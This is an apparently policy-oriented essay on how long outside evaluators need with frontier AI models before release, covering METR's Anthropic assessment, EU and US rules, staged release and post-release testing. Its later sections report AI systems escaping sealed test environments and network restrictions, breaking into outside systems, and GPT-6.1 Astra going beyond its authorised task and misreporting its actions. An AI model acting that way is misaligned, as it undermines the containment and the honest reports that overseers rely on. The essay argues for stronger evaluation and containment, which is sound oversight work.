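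*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the evidence it had: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff numbers, surveys of how much AI helped each team, records of code and agent spending, and about 15 interviews it held. An evaluator who can only send requests to a finished model has none of this evidence.

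METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with significant uncertainty.

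The extra time seems to have mattered, because METR's view of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. With only a week, it might have published a view that it later abandoned. Even after 11 weeks, it was not confident in its assessment.

But an 11-week test of a single model might have been out of date by the end. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. By the time an evaluator had finished an 11-week test of the July model, Anthropic would have trained two more. Long engagements are therefore better suited to questions about a company, because the answers stay useful when one model replaces another.

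The public has to take much of METR's report on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report METR submitted was about 100 pages long. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a conclusion depended on it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research, which is a reasonable concern.

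### Staged release and testing after release

A developer can also release a model in stages. The EU code suggests giving access to vetted users first and expanding it as monitoring results come in. If the first stage lasted four weeks, evaluators would have time for three consecutive nine-day runs before the general public could use the model. They would also be testing the version that people were using.

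Testing can continue after a full release. Under the code, developers should give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally may not delay publishing the findings by more than 30 business days.

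The code also requires developers to report to the EU's AI Office on the risks of their models. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is less than a month away. They must also update it if further training, new tools, more computing during use, better evaluation methods or anything else seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A developer that deliberately makes such a change to a model must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. So an evaluator who discovers a much better scaffold three months after release could give the developer a reason to reconsider its original assessment.

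If long tests finish after release, people may misuse the model before the results arrive. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it serves through an API, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Even with an API, developers who plan to finish the long tests after release should probably start with safeguards meant for a stronger model and relax them only if the results justify it.

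### What the rules say about time

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so two days of access would also fit the framework. The framework covers government access, so it gives outside groups such as METR no extra time. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies screen models before release, rather than a strict industry-wide requirement.

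OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September 2026. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This pledge is also voluntary, and an auditor can review a company's practices without running any long tasks on its next model. The pledge may lead to better oversight, but it doesn't by itself guarantee an evaluator any time with a checkpoint.

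Under the EU code, developers must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The code mentions at least 20 business days only as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

A new kind of test with nine-day runs might therefore justify a longer period. But the 20 days also include design and debugging, some of which doesn't require the new model. It is unclear from the wording whether evaluators would have the final checkpoint for all 20 days.

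The code covers several practical problems with long tasks. It calls for enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and for engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. Outside evaluators should get adequate time and resources on the same basis as internal teams. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code is voluntary too, but following it is one way for developers to meet their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act.

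### The case for short windows

A developer that waits loses ground if its competitors don't wait. At the current pace, a four-week wait is about a quarter of the time in which time horizons double. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, though users would still have to wait for improvements, including safety fixes.

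Long tests may also add little when an update is small. The EU code's exemption for similarly safe models requires that the new model score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different risks, or know of any change in the model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase risk. This seems reasonable, since experienced evaluators are scarce and could spend the month on a model that is actually new. However, a developer may be unaware of a change in behaviour because it has not tested for one.

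Security is another reason to keep early access short, because each extra week gives attackers more time to steal an evaluator's credentials or private information about the model. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments can provide deeper access under stronger security controls, so moving evaluators inside the company may reduce this risk.

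Running the tests can be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a benchmark, and Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of outside organisations. A multi-day run gives an agent more time to find a way out. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that got around its network restrictions during training in September. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. Evaluators who want longer runs therefore need reliable containment and someone who can stop a run at any hour.

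These arguments support shorter windows mainly when a developer has good reason to think a new model is no riskier than the last. That assumption can be wrong, as it would have been for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, despite the small change in version number.

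GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. According to Mint, the model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. This trade-off also matters for long tasks, where a persistent agent is more useful but has more opportunities to exceed its instructions.

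The decision is good evidence that test results can lead a developer to drop a planned release, even when delay is costly. It is weaker evidence about outside evaluations, because OpenAI ran these tests itself, while under unusual scrutiny because of several incidents. OpenAI also had its results before the planned launch month began. An outside evaluator who delivers a preliminary report a few days before a launch leaves the developer much less time to investigate the findings or change its plans.
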